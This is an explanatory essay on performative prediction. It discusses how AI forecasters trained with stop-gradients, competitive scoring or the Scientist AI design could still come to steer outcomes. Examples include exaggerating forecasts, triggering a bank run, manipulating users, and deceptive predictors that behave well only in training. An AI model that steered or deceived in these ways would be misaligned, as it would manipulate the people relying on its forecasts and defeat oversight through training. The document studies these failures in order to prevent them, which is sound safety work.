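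Armstrong says the danger depends partly on how self-confirming these exotic outcomes are compared with mundane ones, which he thinks is very hard to judge. He says it also depends on whether the AI can explore them well enough to find a forecast that comes true. That depends on the form of the forecast. If it is a single whole-number percentage, a solver can try all 101 possibilities. A long report could contain arguments, instructions or threats, and there are far more possible reports than anyone could check. A predictor with a poor model of its readers would probably find only ordinary fixed points, while one with an excellent model could find the strange ones too. Being able to predict its own influence therefore makes a predictor more likely to fail in this way.

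### Leaving the choice to a scaffold

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to supply the response function and the scaffold to choose a forecast q that satisfies what they call the performative prediction consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

This is the condition f(p) = p, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true response.

If several values satisfy the constraint, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues accept criteria such as calibration on the fixed dataset and the predictor's own estimates of harm. In the bank example, a scaffold whose rule is to prefer the lowest risk of failure would release the forecast of 0%. This is steering, because the scaffold selects the forecast for its effect, but people wrote the rule, and others can read and object to it.

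As a second check, a guardrail compares the predicted risk of a harmful event if the system releases the forecast with the risk if it releases nothing, and withholds the forecast if the difference is too large. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the risk. Suppose the bank has a 3% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Releasing 50% would raise the log-odds of failure from about −3.5 to 0, and releasing 100% would raise them much further. A guardrail that allowed a rise of at most 1 would block both forecasts but allow 0%.

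Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. That is easy in the bank example, but if either of two election forecasts would come true once published, a rule for choosing between them would also determine the winner. Bengio and colleagues call defining harm a very difficult normative question and do not try to answer it.

The scaffold can also choose only among the candidates its search finds. If it searches by halving the range, it finds 50% for the bank and stops, leaving no other candidate to compare under the rule about harm. Auditors would therefore have to check how the scaffold generates candidates as well as how it ranks them.

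Sometimes no forecast would come true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is much too high, and any forecast of 70% or below is too low.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that in such cases the scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the constraint. For this patient, that is 70%, which is 20 points too low, while any higher forecast is at least 50 points too high. But at 70% the patient gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying. If the unit also gives no extra care when it has no forecast, the guardrail might not block the 70% forecast, because releasing it is no worse than releasing no forecast. Bengio and colleagues say that their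 measure of harm assumes that releasing no forecast is the cautious option. The scaffold would need a further rule for cases like this, such as releasing two forecasts, one with extra care and one without.

### Making forecasters compete

A pair of conditional forecasts would tell the unit what it needs to know, but would give the forecaster the same motive to lie as the charity's choice between two projects. If the forecaster honestly reports a 90% chance of death without extra care and a 20% chance with it, the patient gets the care and the expected quadratic score is −0.16. If it falsely reports a 95% chance of death with extra care, the unit withholds the care and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.09.

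Hudson proposes to remove this motive by scoring forecasters against each other. Each of two forecasters receives its own score minus the other's, so one can gain only what the other loses. If both know the true chances and both tell the lie, the unit withholds the extra care, each scores −0.09, and the difference is zero. This is not an equilibrium, because either could do better by telling the truth. If one did, the average forecast for extra care would fall to 57.5%, the unit would provide the care, and the honest forecaster would score −0.16 against the liar's −0.72.

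Moving the patient into the more predictable group brings no advantage, because it raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of such a contest, the decision maker takes the action they most prefer and receives honest forecasts about it. With two forecasters, averaging the forecasts works, given a standard assumption about the decision maker's preferences. With more than two, the decision maker need only consider the most favourable forecast for each action. Hudson also proves that no other scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this result, which suggests that the right incentives won't arise by accident.

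The contest doesn't strictly require honesty about actions that nobody takes. The decision maker can add that requirement by always taking an action on which the forecasts differ, or the action that looks best if the forecasts all agree. But this works only if the forecasters know the true chances exactly, because even a slight error in one forecast can lead the decision maker to an arbitrary action. Alternatively, the decision maker can sometimes choose at random. Chen and colleagues' remedy gives every action some chance of being chosen, but in Hudson's contest the decision maker can limit the random choice to actions they find acceptable, and will get honest forecasts about those.

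The same subtraction works when there is just one public forecast. Suppose one forecaster publishes p and a second, who has seen it, submits a private forecast. The second does best by submitting f(p). Under the quadratic score, the publisher's net result is then

−(p − f(p))².

For the campaign, publishing 100% now scores −0.04 and publishing 60% scores zero, so the publisher no longer benefits from exaggerating. In general, the publisher chooses a fixed point if there is one, but it has no reason to prefer one over another, because they all score zero. For the bank with a 10% risk in calm conditions, the publisher no longer gains from starting a run.

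It doesn't lose by starting one either. The contest removes the preference for predictable outcomes without replacing it, so the choice of forecast still depends on the starting point, the method or some other preference.

The indifference also depends on the forecasters knowing in advance whose forecast people will read. Suppose both submit sealed forecasts for the original bank and a coin toss decides which to publish. If both submit 0%, one of them can gain by switching to 90%. If its forecast is published, the chance of failure rises to 97.2% and it beats its rival by 0.94 points. If the rival's 0% is published, the bank is safe and the forecaster that switched loses by 0.81. On average, switching gains it about 0.065 points.

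### The contest in experiments

Hudson tested the contest for conditional forecasts in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences read the forecasts and was more likely to take actions that seemed better. The training gradient for each model's score included the forecast's effect on the decision, so training rewarded models for influencing the choice.

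One model was trained on its own score. A second competed against a copy that made identical forecasts, and a third against a slightly different version, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the network. The first model became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because it had learned to influence that choice. Its accuracy across all actions improved early on and then fell sharply, and its decision maker's results levelled off sooner and lower. Both competing models kept improving on all three measures.

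In a second experiment, Hudson took a model that had already learned to influence decisions and tried to train it to stop. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as deleting the influence term. This follows from the algebra, since a change in the outcome alters both scores by the same influence term. Subtracting the copy's score cancels that term and leaves the same derivative as a stop-gradient. Competition against a slightly different version reduced the behavior faster and further than deleting the term. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate version an incentive to get its action chosen.

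The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule and how the decision maker combined the forecasts. They show that the incentives work as the theory predicts, but they come from one small artificial world.

The main theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. When they don't, the contest can reward lying. Suppose the second forecaster in the intensive care unit knows nothing and always says 50%. If the first is honest, the average forecasts are 70% without extra care and 35% with it, so the patient gets the care. The first forecaster scores −0.16 to the second's −0.25 and wins by 0.09. If it lies and says 95% with extra care, that average rises to 72.5% and the unit withholds the care. The first forecaster then scores −0.09 to the second's −0.25 and wins by 0.16.

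Instead of trying to make the outcome predictable, the forecaster now has a motive to steer it to where the rival's forecast is less accurate. Here the rival is wrong by 40 points about untreated patients and by 30 points about treated ones, so the forecaster gains by lying to keep the patient untreated.

Hudson considers the problem less serious when both forecasters are parts of a single system, because two copies of one model would have the same information. The copies that disagreed slightly in the experiments did not become dishonest, but they differed only through random noise, and neither had information that the other lacked. Also, if one of two identical copies predicts that the other will match its every forecast, it will expect a net score of zero whatever it forecasts, so the contest gives it no incentive to be accurate.

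## How a predictor trained with the cut could still come to steer

A stop-gradient removes the reward for exploiting the response function f, but a predictor can acquire habits that nothing rewarded. The argument that it will start to steer has four premises:

1. The predictor knows how readers will respond to its forecasts.
2. It compares several possible forecasts before giving one.
3. Its training did not distinguish "publish what I will believe once this is public" from "publish what will score best".
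4. Once its forecasts have readers, it follows the rule about scores.

For the fundraising campaign, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest rule gives 60% and the score-seeking rule gives 100%. If all four premises are true, a predictor that never gained anything by influencing donors will publish 100% as soon as donors start reading its forecasts.

### Does the predictor need a model of itself?

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steve Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, proposed an oracle whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". He hoped at the time that this would block the argument, because the oracle would not know that its output could affect anything and so could not choose an output for its effect.

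A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but said that nobody knew how to build one. Rubi and Johannes also think it would be difficult, because developers would have to find and remove the model's representation of itself, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model could never infer its own existence. A fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough for that inference. The designers of the Scientist AI don't want a predictor unaware of itself anyway, because they need one that can estimate the effects of its released answers.

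Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes wrote that "self-awareness" had been the wrong term. He now thinks the important question is why each step of a computation takes place, and that a predictor is harmless if no step is more likely to happen because of that step's expected effects on the outside world. He gives the example of a system that has to predict a record of its own internal activity along with everything else. It could learn some of its own patterns, and so model itself, without ever steering its activity to make the next record easier to predict.

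Byrnes cites Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story about an imaginary prediction machine, on the danger that a system trained on predictions could learn to manipulate events. John Maxwell discusses the same machine in "Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness". He argues that it could arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts without any self-model, as long as it treats some forecaster as always right and revises its picture of the future until its parts are consistent.

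Suppose the machine first models this forecaster as giving the campaign a 90% chance. Donors would then bring the true chance to 75%, which contradicts the assumption that the forecaster is always right. The machine changes the modeled forecast to 75%, which brings the true chance to 67.5%, and keeps revising until the forecast and the true chance are both 60%. The modeled forecaster could be another machine, or the same machine seen from outside. When a reader questioned the argument, Maxwell conceded that this outcome was not certain, because it depends on how the machine revises its model.

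This procedure ends at the honest forecast in the campaign case, but in the case of the bank whose depositors may panic, it could end at a forecast that causes a run. A self-model is therefore not enough to make a predictor steer, and removing the self-model doesn't make the predictor's influence safe.

### Comparing forecasts before answering

A predictor may know f and still give its forecast without considering any alternatives. Language models, for example, learn how probable each possible next word of a text is, given the words before it. A commenter on *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, another of Byrnes's posts, argues that a system that learns only these probabilities gains nothing by searching through possible futures. The post itself points out that some looking ahead is unavoidable. Whether "I bought" continues with "a" or "an" depends on the word that follows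 the article. But predicting which noun someone wrote is different from comparing the effects of one's own possible answers.

When forecasts are public, predicting a forecast's effect is closer to choosing a forecast for its effect. A predictor that finds a fixed point by trying different values of p is already comparing forecasts by their consequences, because it is looking for a p that equals f(p). To seek the best score instead, it would only have to calculate S(p, f(p)) for each candidate and choose the one with the highest score.

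The premise is therefore much more plausible for a predictor that solves for its own fixed point than for one that only answers interventional queries. The latter can estimate that publishing 90% would lead to a 75% chance without evaluating whether 90% should be published. Bengio and colleagues leave the comparison of possible forecasts to the scaffold, where people can inspect the criterion.

### Old records leave the rule open

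Suppose 60% of the campaigns in an archive succeeded, and the model's forecasts during training can't change that. The honest rule and the score-seeking rule both give 60%, so training on the archive rewards them equally, however many records it contains.

Byrnes calls this kind of training postdiction, because the answer already exists when the model makes its guess. For example, GPT-3, an early large language model, learned from texts that people had probably written years before. Byrnes recommends postdiction as an easy way to make a predictor safer, since a model can't gain by trying to change an answer that is already fixed.

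That is true, but it does not make the model avoid manipulation later. Krueger and colleagues note that removing or hiding an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. Rubi and Johannes conclude that nobody can tell from such training how an oracle will behave once its predictions matter. The oracle might even follow another rule and forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer.

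| Rule | Forecast for the archive | Forecast for a live campaign | True chance after publication | Cut gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen if nobody read this | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.1 |
| What I will believe once this is public | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| What will score best | 60% | 100% | 80% | −0.4 |

Rubi and Johannes describe further rules that perform equally well on old records. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions. One that minimised its total error would do best by discouraging people from asking anything. An oracle that aimed to make its forecasts look accurate in hindsight might use any later opportunity to make an earlier forecast come true.

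### Live outcomes correct the score-seeker

The last column of the table shows how training on live campaigns with the ordinary gradient changes each forecast. The score-seeking rule gives 100%, which has the best expected score, but the cut gradient there is −0.4, so training lowers the forecast. The rule that ignores readers gives 50%, and training raises it. Only the honest rule gives a forecast that training doesn't change.

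A simple model shows how this could change the rule itself. Suppose the predictor publishes a blend of the two forecasts, with weight m on score-seeking and 1 − m on honesty. For the live campaign, it publishes 0.6 + 0.4m. The cut gradient at that forecast is −0.4m, and the forecast rises by 0.4 for each unit of m, so the derivative with respect to m is

0.4 × (−0.4m) = −0.16m.

If each training step adds a tenth of this derivative, m halves about every 43 steps. For the archive, both rules give the same forecast, so the derivative is zero and m keeps its starting value.

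This means that a small share of live cases could be enough. If live campaigns make up 1% of the training data, m still halves about every 4,300 steps, because the other 99% do not push it back up. (In a real network, something else might push it up, such as a general tendency to learn search procedures.)

A real predictor could also keep searching for the forecast that scores best and learn to adjust the result. Subtracting 40 points would turn the 100% for this campaign into an honest 60%. But for the weaker campaign, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the search gives 0% and the honest forecast is 40%, so the predictor would have to add 40 points. The more the training cases vary, the more complicated such an adjustment becomes, and the more likely training is to weaken the search instead. Hudson's experiments offer some support for this, since deleting the influence term reduced manipulation in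 a model that had already learned to manipulate.

Training data in which the model's forecasts affect outcomes may therefore be safer than data in which they do not. A developer who keeps the predictor from the public until it is ready prevents harm during training, but also prevents training from correcting a score-seeker.

The benefit depends on the training method, since policy gradients would reward the score-seeker on the same live campaigns. It also depends on the events. For the bank with a 10% risk in calm conditions, the score-seeker's forecast of 100% comes true, so the cut gradient is zero. A predictor could learn to publish only forecasts that come true and still choose among them by score. Live training with the stop-gradient never corrects this form of steering.

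Live data can also distort a predictor that has no tendency to steer. Byrnes imagines a system that learns from stock prices while people secretly watch its expectations. When it expects a price to rise, they buy, which raises the price. They do nothing when it expects a fall, because they don't like betting on falls. Expected rises therefore come true more often than expected falls, and the system gradually stops expecting falls. Byrnes suggests telling the system when people have acted on its expectations, so that it can learn why the price rose.

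Live campaigns could not provide the correction for the Scientist AI, because its design excludes such feedback within a training run. Its developers would have to use simulated readers and detach the released forecast. The simulation would then correct the score-seeker in the same way, provided the predictor treated simulated donors as it would real ones.

### Which rule is simpler?

If a predictor is trained only on old records, the argument depends on how the predictor generalises. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honesty. The honest rule and the score-seeking rule both require the predictor to estimate probabilities, but the score-seeking rule also requires it to calculate which report would score best. That calculation never changes the answer in training, so a learning process that favours simple solutions should leave it out.

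This argument supports the honest rule less strongly when forecasts are public, because finding a fixed point also takes extra calculation. The simplest predictor may just report its first estimate and ignore the effect of publishing it. For the campaign, it would publish 50%, which is five points too low, but it would not be steering. Simplicity therefore counts against score-seeking but doesn't favour the forecast the developers want.

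It might not even count against score-seeking. In the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a reader argued that training could produce a model that tries to affect the world because such a model is simple, even if nothing in training selected for those effects. Byrnes replied that a model unable to plan in the real world would be simpler still and would predict the past equally well. He anticipated the objection, which the reader confirmed, that the ability to plan might come with other skills a good predictor needs, such as building models and searching over strategies. Byrnes was inclined to reject this objection, but not with great certainty.

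Much of this disagreement depends on what the predictor has already learned to do. If it already searches for its own fixed points, it needs only a different search criterion to become score-seeking. If it has only answered questions about what a given forecast would cause, it would have to develop the whole search without being rewarded for it. The predictor's design can therefore make the last premise more or less likely, although nobody can tell from the training data whether the premise holds.

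### Searching for the best answer

Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though no gradient runs through that influence. They are generalisation from old records, a search that ranks forecasts by expected score, selection by something other than the gradient, and the development of powerful models by methods that do not use gradients.

Developers may themselves add a search after training. *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* gives the example of researchers who ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then give it journal articles about whichever material it names. Suppose articles about pyrite tend to be strange and those about hematite clear. If the system evaluates each possible answer together with the text it predicts will follow, it may name hematite because the articles about it will be easier to predict.

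For example, the system might assign a 60% probability to pyrite being the right answer and 40% to hematite. Suppose it also predicts that the answer "pyrite" will be followed by one of 1,000 equally likely articles, and "hematite" by one of ten equally likely articles. Each text that names pyrite then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.06%, and each text that names hematite has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. A search for the single most probable text therefore returns one that names hematite, even though the texts that name pyrite have a total probability of 60%.

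A commenter pointed out this mistake and suggested drawing the answer at random from the model's probabilities, which would give pyrite 60% of the time. Byrnes agreed that the search was illogical, but he still expected practical systems to use shortcuts that cause such errors.

The same kind of search could make a forecasting site exaggerate. Suppose a language model has read records of campaigns like the original one. Half of the campaigns had a published forecast of 60%, and the other half had one of 100%.

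| Complete record | Probability |
|---|---|
| Forecast of 100%, campaign succeeds | 40% |
| Forecast of 60%, campaign succeeds | 30% |
| Forecast of 60%, campaign fails | 20% |
| Forecast of 100%, campaign fails | 10% |

If the site searches for the most probable complete record and publishes the forecast in that record, it publishes 100%. The model's probabilities are all correct, and it has no preference about campaigns or scores. The search selects 100% because of what usually follows it. A stop-gradient in training can't prevent this, because the search happens after training.

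A predictor might also learn to search on its own. Researchers call a learned model that does its own optimisation a mesa-optimiser. Byrnes expects good predictors to contain such searches but thinks most of them are harmless. For example, a model might try several ways of interpreting its data and use whichever fits best. He considers a search dangerous only if it selects steps for their effects on the outside world.

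In the discussion of the solar cell example, the commenter who had suggested random sampling also doubted that gradient descent would train a model to manipulate its future inputs. Byrnes had imagined a model that interrupts a sentence about European law with a plea for help, because it predicts that people will respond by giving it predictable inputs. The plea is a bad prediction of the next words, so the gradient makes it less likely, regardless of its later effects. Byrnes replied that the behaviour could still arise as a side effect of habits that training rewards, such as choosing the interpretation that makes a whole passage most plausible. He left it to others to test experimentally whether modern language models do this.

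Live training can correct a learned search only if the search affects the model's forecasts in training. The reader who questioned Byrnes about simplicity was especially worried about deceptive models, which perform well in training while pursuing another aim. A deceptive predictor could publish 60% for every campaign in training, and the gradient would then have nothing to correct.

### Selecting the version that scores best

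Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that performs best. Suppose they test two versions on live campaigns. One publishes 60% and has an expected score of −0.24, while the other publishes 100% and has an expected score of −0.20. With 100 campaigns for each version, the exaggerating version scores higher about 83% of the time. Because the developers compare actual scores, they would usually keep that version whether or not the training gradient contained the influence term.

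Testing on the archive would expose a version that always exaggerates. If 60% of the old campaigns succeeded, it would score −0.40 by publishing 100%, while the honest version would score −0.24 by publishing 60%. But a score-seeker that can detect that the old outcomes are settled would also publish 60% for them, so it would tie with the honest version.

The same problem can arise when developers choose training settings, such as the step size, even if the stop-gradient stays in the code throughout. Treutlein and Hudson point out that if a search over training algorithms scores each one by its accumulated loss, it will favour algorithms that exploit their influence on outcomes.

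Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection with a predictor too simple to represent its own influence. It has no inputs and learns only two numbers, its predictions for two random quantities that both average zero. The penalty is the squared error, so the best predictions are both zero if their influence is ignored. But if one particular prediction exceeds 0.5, the other quantity stops varying on the next step. If that quantity's variance is 1, for instance, a prediction just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the average penalty on one quantity and removes an average penalty of 1 on the other.

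Ordinary gradient descent almost never led to this trade. The gradient for each prediction does not include its effect on the next step, so it pulls both numbers towards zero. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the predictions often rose above 0.5. Each learner still used the same gradient between rounds of selection, but learners whose predictions had risen above 0.5 could score better and be copied.

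In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self or defect. Defecting always raised the current step's reward by half a point but lowered the next step's reward by a full point. The learning algorithm was meant to optimize only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. Ordinary training did produce defection, but population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and frequent selection.

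Selection led to cooperation even when it took place after every step and so could not directly reward agents for considering later steps. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step, and therefore starts in a better position. Cooperation then appears to bring an immediate benefit. They found a similar effect in Q-learning without selection between learners. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

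Their third experiment simulated a news service that predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article increases the user's interest in its topic, and users who see articles they like become more likely to return. The service can therefore become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster. It also changed users' interests faster and by more overall, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service.

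Among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained with selection caused larger changes than equally accurate learners trained without it, so greater accuracy alone did not explain the difference. Below 60%, the learners trained with selection caused smaller changes. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong predictors could take advantage of the opportunity.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes the next step easier then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours it. In the first two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training, although up to 20% of choices were still cooperative with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping did not work well in the simulated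 news service.

Context swapping would not help the forecasting site either. In these experiments, a prediction affects later targets, so the researchers can move the learner elsewhere before it benefits. On the site, a forecast of 100% for the campaign improves its own expected score, and the forecaster receives that score before anyone could move the forecaster.

The experiments show that selection can favour steering even when the gradient does not, and that the predictor needs neither a self-model nor a search. The predictor also doesn't need to know f, because selection can favour a number that works even if no learner represents why it works. The results don't show how often selection causes manipulation in practice, because the experimenters built an opportunity for it into each environment.

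Developers can follow Bengio and colleagues' rule against such selection by comparing versions on settled questions, or by scoring all of them on the same published outcomes. But they can't impose the rule on customers. If two forecasting companies publish their average scores, customers who want accurate forecasts may choose the company whose forecasts make events more predictable. The other company then loses business, even if neither meant to steer.

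### Learning from forecasters who steered

A model can also learn to steer by imitating people who do. Many people publish forecasts to influence others, and a large body of training text will include their forecasts along with honest ones. To predict that text accurately, the model has to predict what these people say.

Suppose honest sites published a forecast of 60% for three-quarters of the campaigns in the training text, and supporters published 100% for the rest. A language model that reproduces these forecasts in proportion will output 100% a quarter of the time. The stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because the model is trained to match what people wrote, and for a quarter of the campaigns they wrote 100%.

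Asking the model to imitate the most accurate forecasters could make this worse, because the supporters have a better average score than the honest sites. If the model has learned which forecasters have the best records, it will respond by imitating the supporters and forecasting 100%.

This qualifies the case for training data that contains influential forecasts. Records of other people's forecasts can teach the model how donors respond, which makes it better able to steer. They do not correct a score-seeker as live training does, because the model's own forecasts still have no effect on the outcomes it trains on. If the model also learns to reproduce the recorded forecasts, it may pick up the habits of the people who made them.

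Developers can reduce this risk by using a recorded forecast only as information about the case. If a supporter published a forecast of 100%, the model should learn to predict an 80% chance that the campaign succeeds. It can then learn from the supporter's influence without learning to repeat the forecast.

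## The argument that a predictor can know its influence and not use it

Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor trained with the cut could still come to steer outcomes, but argue that this would be extremely unlikely for their Scientist AI. They reason that the probabilities its training aims at are not chosen to bring about any outcome, and that a predictor that steered towards serious harm would be so unusual that training could produce it only by accident. They support this with mathematics and argument, not tests of a finished system.

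### A target with no stake in the outcome

Training pushes the predictor towards the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a prior. A prior gives each theory of how the world works a probability before any data come in. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours simpler theories. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of theories that made the data likely and lowers that of the rest, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior.

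Suppose two theories about donors start out equally probable. On the first, donors follow forecasts, and the chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. On the second, they ignore forecasts, and the chance is always 55%. The dataset holds two old campaigns whose forecasts the site chose at random. One had a forecast of 90% and succeeded, which had a 75% chance on the first theory and 55% on the second. The other had a forecast of 20% and failed, which had a 60% chance on the first theory and 45% on the second. The probability of both outcomes is therefore 0.45 on the first theory and about 0.25 on the second, which raises the probability that donors follow forecasts to about 65%. If the site now publishes 90% for a new campaign, its chance of success is 0.65 × 75% + 0.35 × 55%, or about 68%.

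No step depends on whether anyone wants the campaign to succeed, or whether people who read the answer of 68% will then donate. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare this ideal to the laws of physics, under which an apple falls the same way no matter who is under the tree.

The people who supply the data may have a stake in the outcome. If a campaign's supporters kept only the records in which a high forecast preceded a success, the posterior would overstate the effect of forecasts. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to serve such an interest.

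Much of the data consists of things people wrote, often to influence others. The design therefore labels each record as either an established fact or a communication act, which is a record that someone said something. If a supporter wrote that a campaign was sure to succeed, the dataset records only that the supporter wrote it. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the record. It must include the claim itself, and the predictor must assign that claim a probability. The predictor can thus learn that supporters exaggerate without learning to exaggerate itself. The full design also starts from a network with random parameters, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people.

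### Predicting consequences without being selected for them

The design's central rule is that training must not favour a predictor because of what releasing its answers causes, is expected to cause or ought to cause. This rule covers the penalty, the updates and the choice between saved versions. The predictor may still be trained to predict consequences.

If the predictor gives the campaign a 60% chance after a 90% forecast is published, and the posterior chance is 68%, training can penalise the eight-point error. Training can't reward the predictor for bringing in donors with one of its answers, or for an answer that a simulation shows would bring them in. Lu and Bengio (2026) write in *AI Safety* that the predictor can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing the change does not improve its training score.

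Bengio (2025) had already described both halves of this rule in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He ruled out any two-way interaction between the predictor and the world during training, and he also ruled out training on anticipated interactions. A predictor trained to reduce its future errors could benefit from giving engineers biased answers that led them to provide more computing power, even if the engineers existed only in its model of the world.

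The predictor learns about its influence through interventional queries, which treat the release of a forecast as an action imposed from outside. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues called evaluating such queries accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues later made accuracy on them a requirement, but their paper has no experiment showing how well training can meet it.

Training later runs on the observed effects of released answers creates a slow feedback loop, as retraining a forecasting site does, though the predictor is still trained only to explain the data. Developers would also need to apply the rule between runs. If they trained ten predictors and kept the one whose released answers had led to the best results, they would be selecting for consequences, even if each run had followed the rule.

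### Relabelling the future

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Roughly, swapping two futures that are indistinguishable under the prior must not change how training goes.

If someone tosses a fair coin after the predictor's release, each possible world in which it lands heads has a partner in which it lands tails, with the same past and the same prior probability. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" exchanges the partners and turns each predictor into another one. For example, a predictor that gives heads a 60% chance becomes one that gives heads a 40% chance.

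In general, a relabelling σ matches possible worlds one to one, preserves their prior probabilities and leaves the past unchanged. The relabelled predictor σQ answers each question as Q answers the relabelled question:

σQ(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

A penalty J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q) for every such relabelling. A training process is consequence-invariant if its updates also respect the exchange:

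chance of moving from Q to Q′ = chance of moving from σQ to σQ′.

The posterior for the coin is 50%, and forecasts of 60% and 40% are equally far from it, so a penalty for distance from the posterior is the same for both. If a training step would move 60% to 59%, it must be just as likely to move 40% to 41%. A penalty with a discount for predictors that favour heads fails the test, because a predictor that gets the discount loses it when the labels "heads" and "tails" are swapped.

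The posterior itself passes the test. A relabelling doesn't change the dataset, which is in the past, or the prior probability of any set of worlds. Each posterior probability is a ratio of two such prior probabilities, so it stays the same.

The condition applies to the training process rather than to the predictor, because a partly trained predictor would almost never satisfy it. A network with random parameters might happen to give heads a probability of 60%. That doesn't violate the condition, but training that favours a bias towards heads over an equal bias towards tails does.

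Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour. A relabelling has to preserve the logic of the whole world, so it rarely just exchanges an event with its opposite. If the past already determines an event, no relabelling can exchange it for a different one, and the condition places no limit on it. They argue that training breaks the symmetry if it rewards one outcome over an equally probable one. The exact relation between the symmetry and the informal rule remains open.

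### What the symmetry prevents, and what it allows

Bengio and colleagues' random walk shows how the condition can prevent a predictor from steering the outcome. In this example, described earlier, a predictor could drive a number from 0 to 20 by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise when the number is below 20 and a 25% chance when it is above 20. Here the number is a walker's position, and a rise is a step to the right.

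To see the symmetry, suppose a random number u between 0 and 1 decides each step. The walker goes right if u is below the released forecast q, and left otherwise. The relabelling replaces u with 1 − u and q with 1 − q. If u is 0.4 and q is 0.7, the walker goes right. After relabelling, u is 0.6 and q is 0.3, so it goes left. The relabelling swaps every path with its mirror image, which has the same prior probability.

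An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

where z is the walker's position. Its forecasts of a step to the right at opposite positions must add up to 100%, and its forecast at 0 must be 50%. Steering to 20 breaks this rule near the centre, though not further out.

| Position z | Steering forecast at z | Steering forecast at −z | Does it fit the symmetry? |
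|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | No, it must be 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% | No, they add up to 150% |
| 30 | 25% | 75% | Yes |

Since the walker starts at 0, an invariant predictor can't send it reliably to 20.

The centre has no such protection, so an invariant predictor may keep pulling the walker back to 0.

The predictor may also push the walker outwards, by forecasting 75% everywhere to the right of 0 and 25% everywhere to the left. The direction of the first step is then random, and the forecasts tend to keep the walker going that way. They also make its steps easier to predict, which lowers the quadratic score's penalty for unpredictability from 0.25 to 0.1875 per step. The mirror symmetry therefore does not by itself exclude steering for a better score, because a preference for predictable outcomes treats left and right alike. The informal rule forbids training that rewards such steering,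 and other relabellings may also exclude it.

The protection also depends on the prior. The mirror image has the same prior probability only if the prior treats released forecasts of q and 1 − q as equally likely, which Bengio and colleagues assume. If the prior were certain that the released forecasts would steer the walker to 20, those forecasts would be the posterior, which always passes. Bengio and colleagues point out that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

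More symmetries give more protection. Suppose the walker moves around a ring instead of along the line, and starts at a random place on it after the predictor's release. Turning the ring by any amount is then a relabelling, so the ring has a symmetry for every position, while the line has only its mirror symmetry. An invariant predictor therefore has to make the same forecast at every position and cannot drive the walker to any particular place, including 0. Bengio and colleagues expect symmetries wherever ordinary language can describe a real one in the world, but do not analyse how many there are.

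### The safety bound

Training that favours no outcome could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the probability of this.

The designers name a harmful event. A predictor is dangerous if releasing the answers that the guardrail doesn't withhold would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing. These odds come from the posterior, since a dangerous predictor's own estimates might be wrong. The theorem groups predictors into bands whose members have nearly the same training penalty.

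R_shell describes networks with random parameters, before any training. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad describes training. It is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band. The bound is

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For example, suppose that at most one in a billion random predictors in each band is dangerous, and that training increases this share at most a thousandfold. Then at most one in a million predictors in each band is dangerous after training. The overall share is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed one in a million, however training moves predictors between bands. The bound holds at every step of training, which matters because real training always stops before it reaches the posterior.

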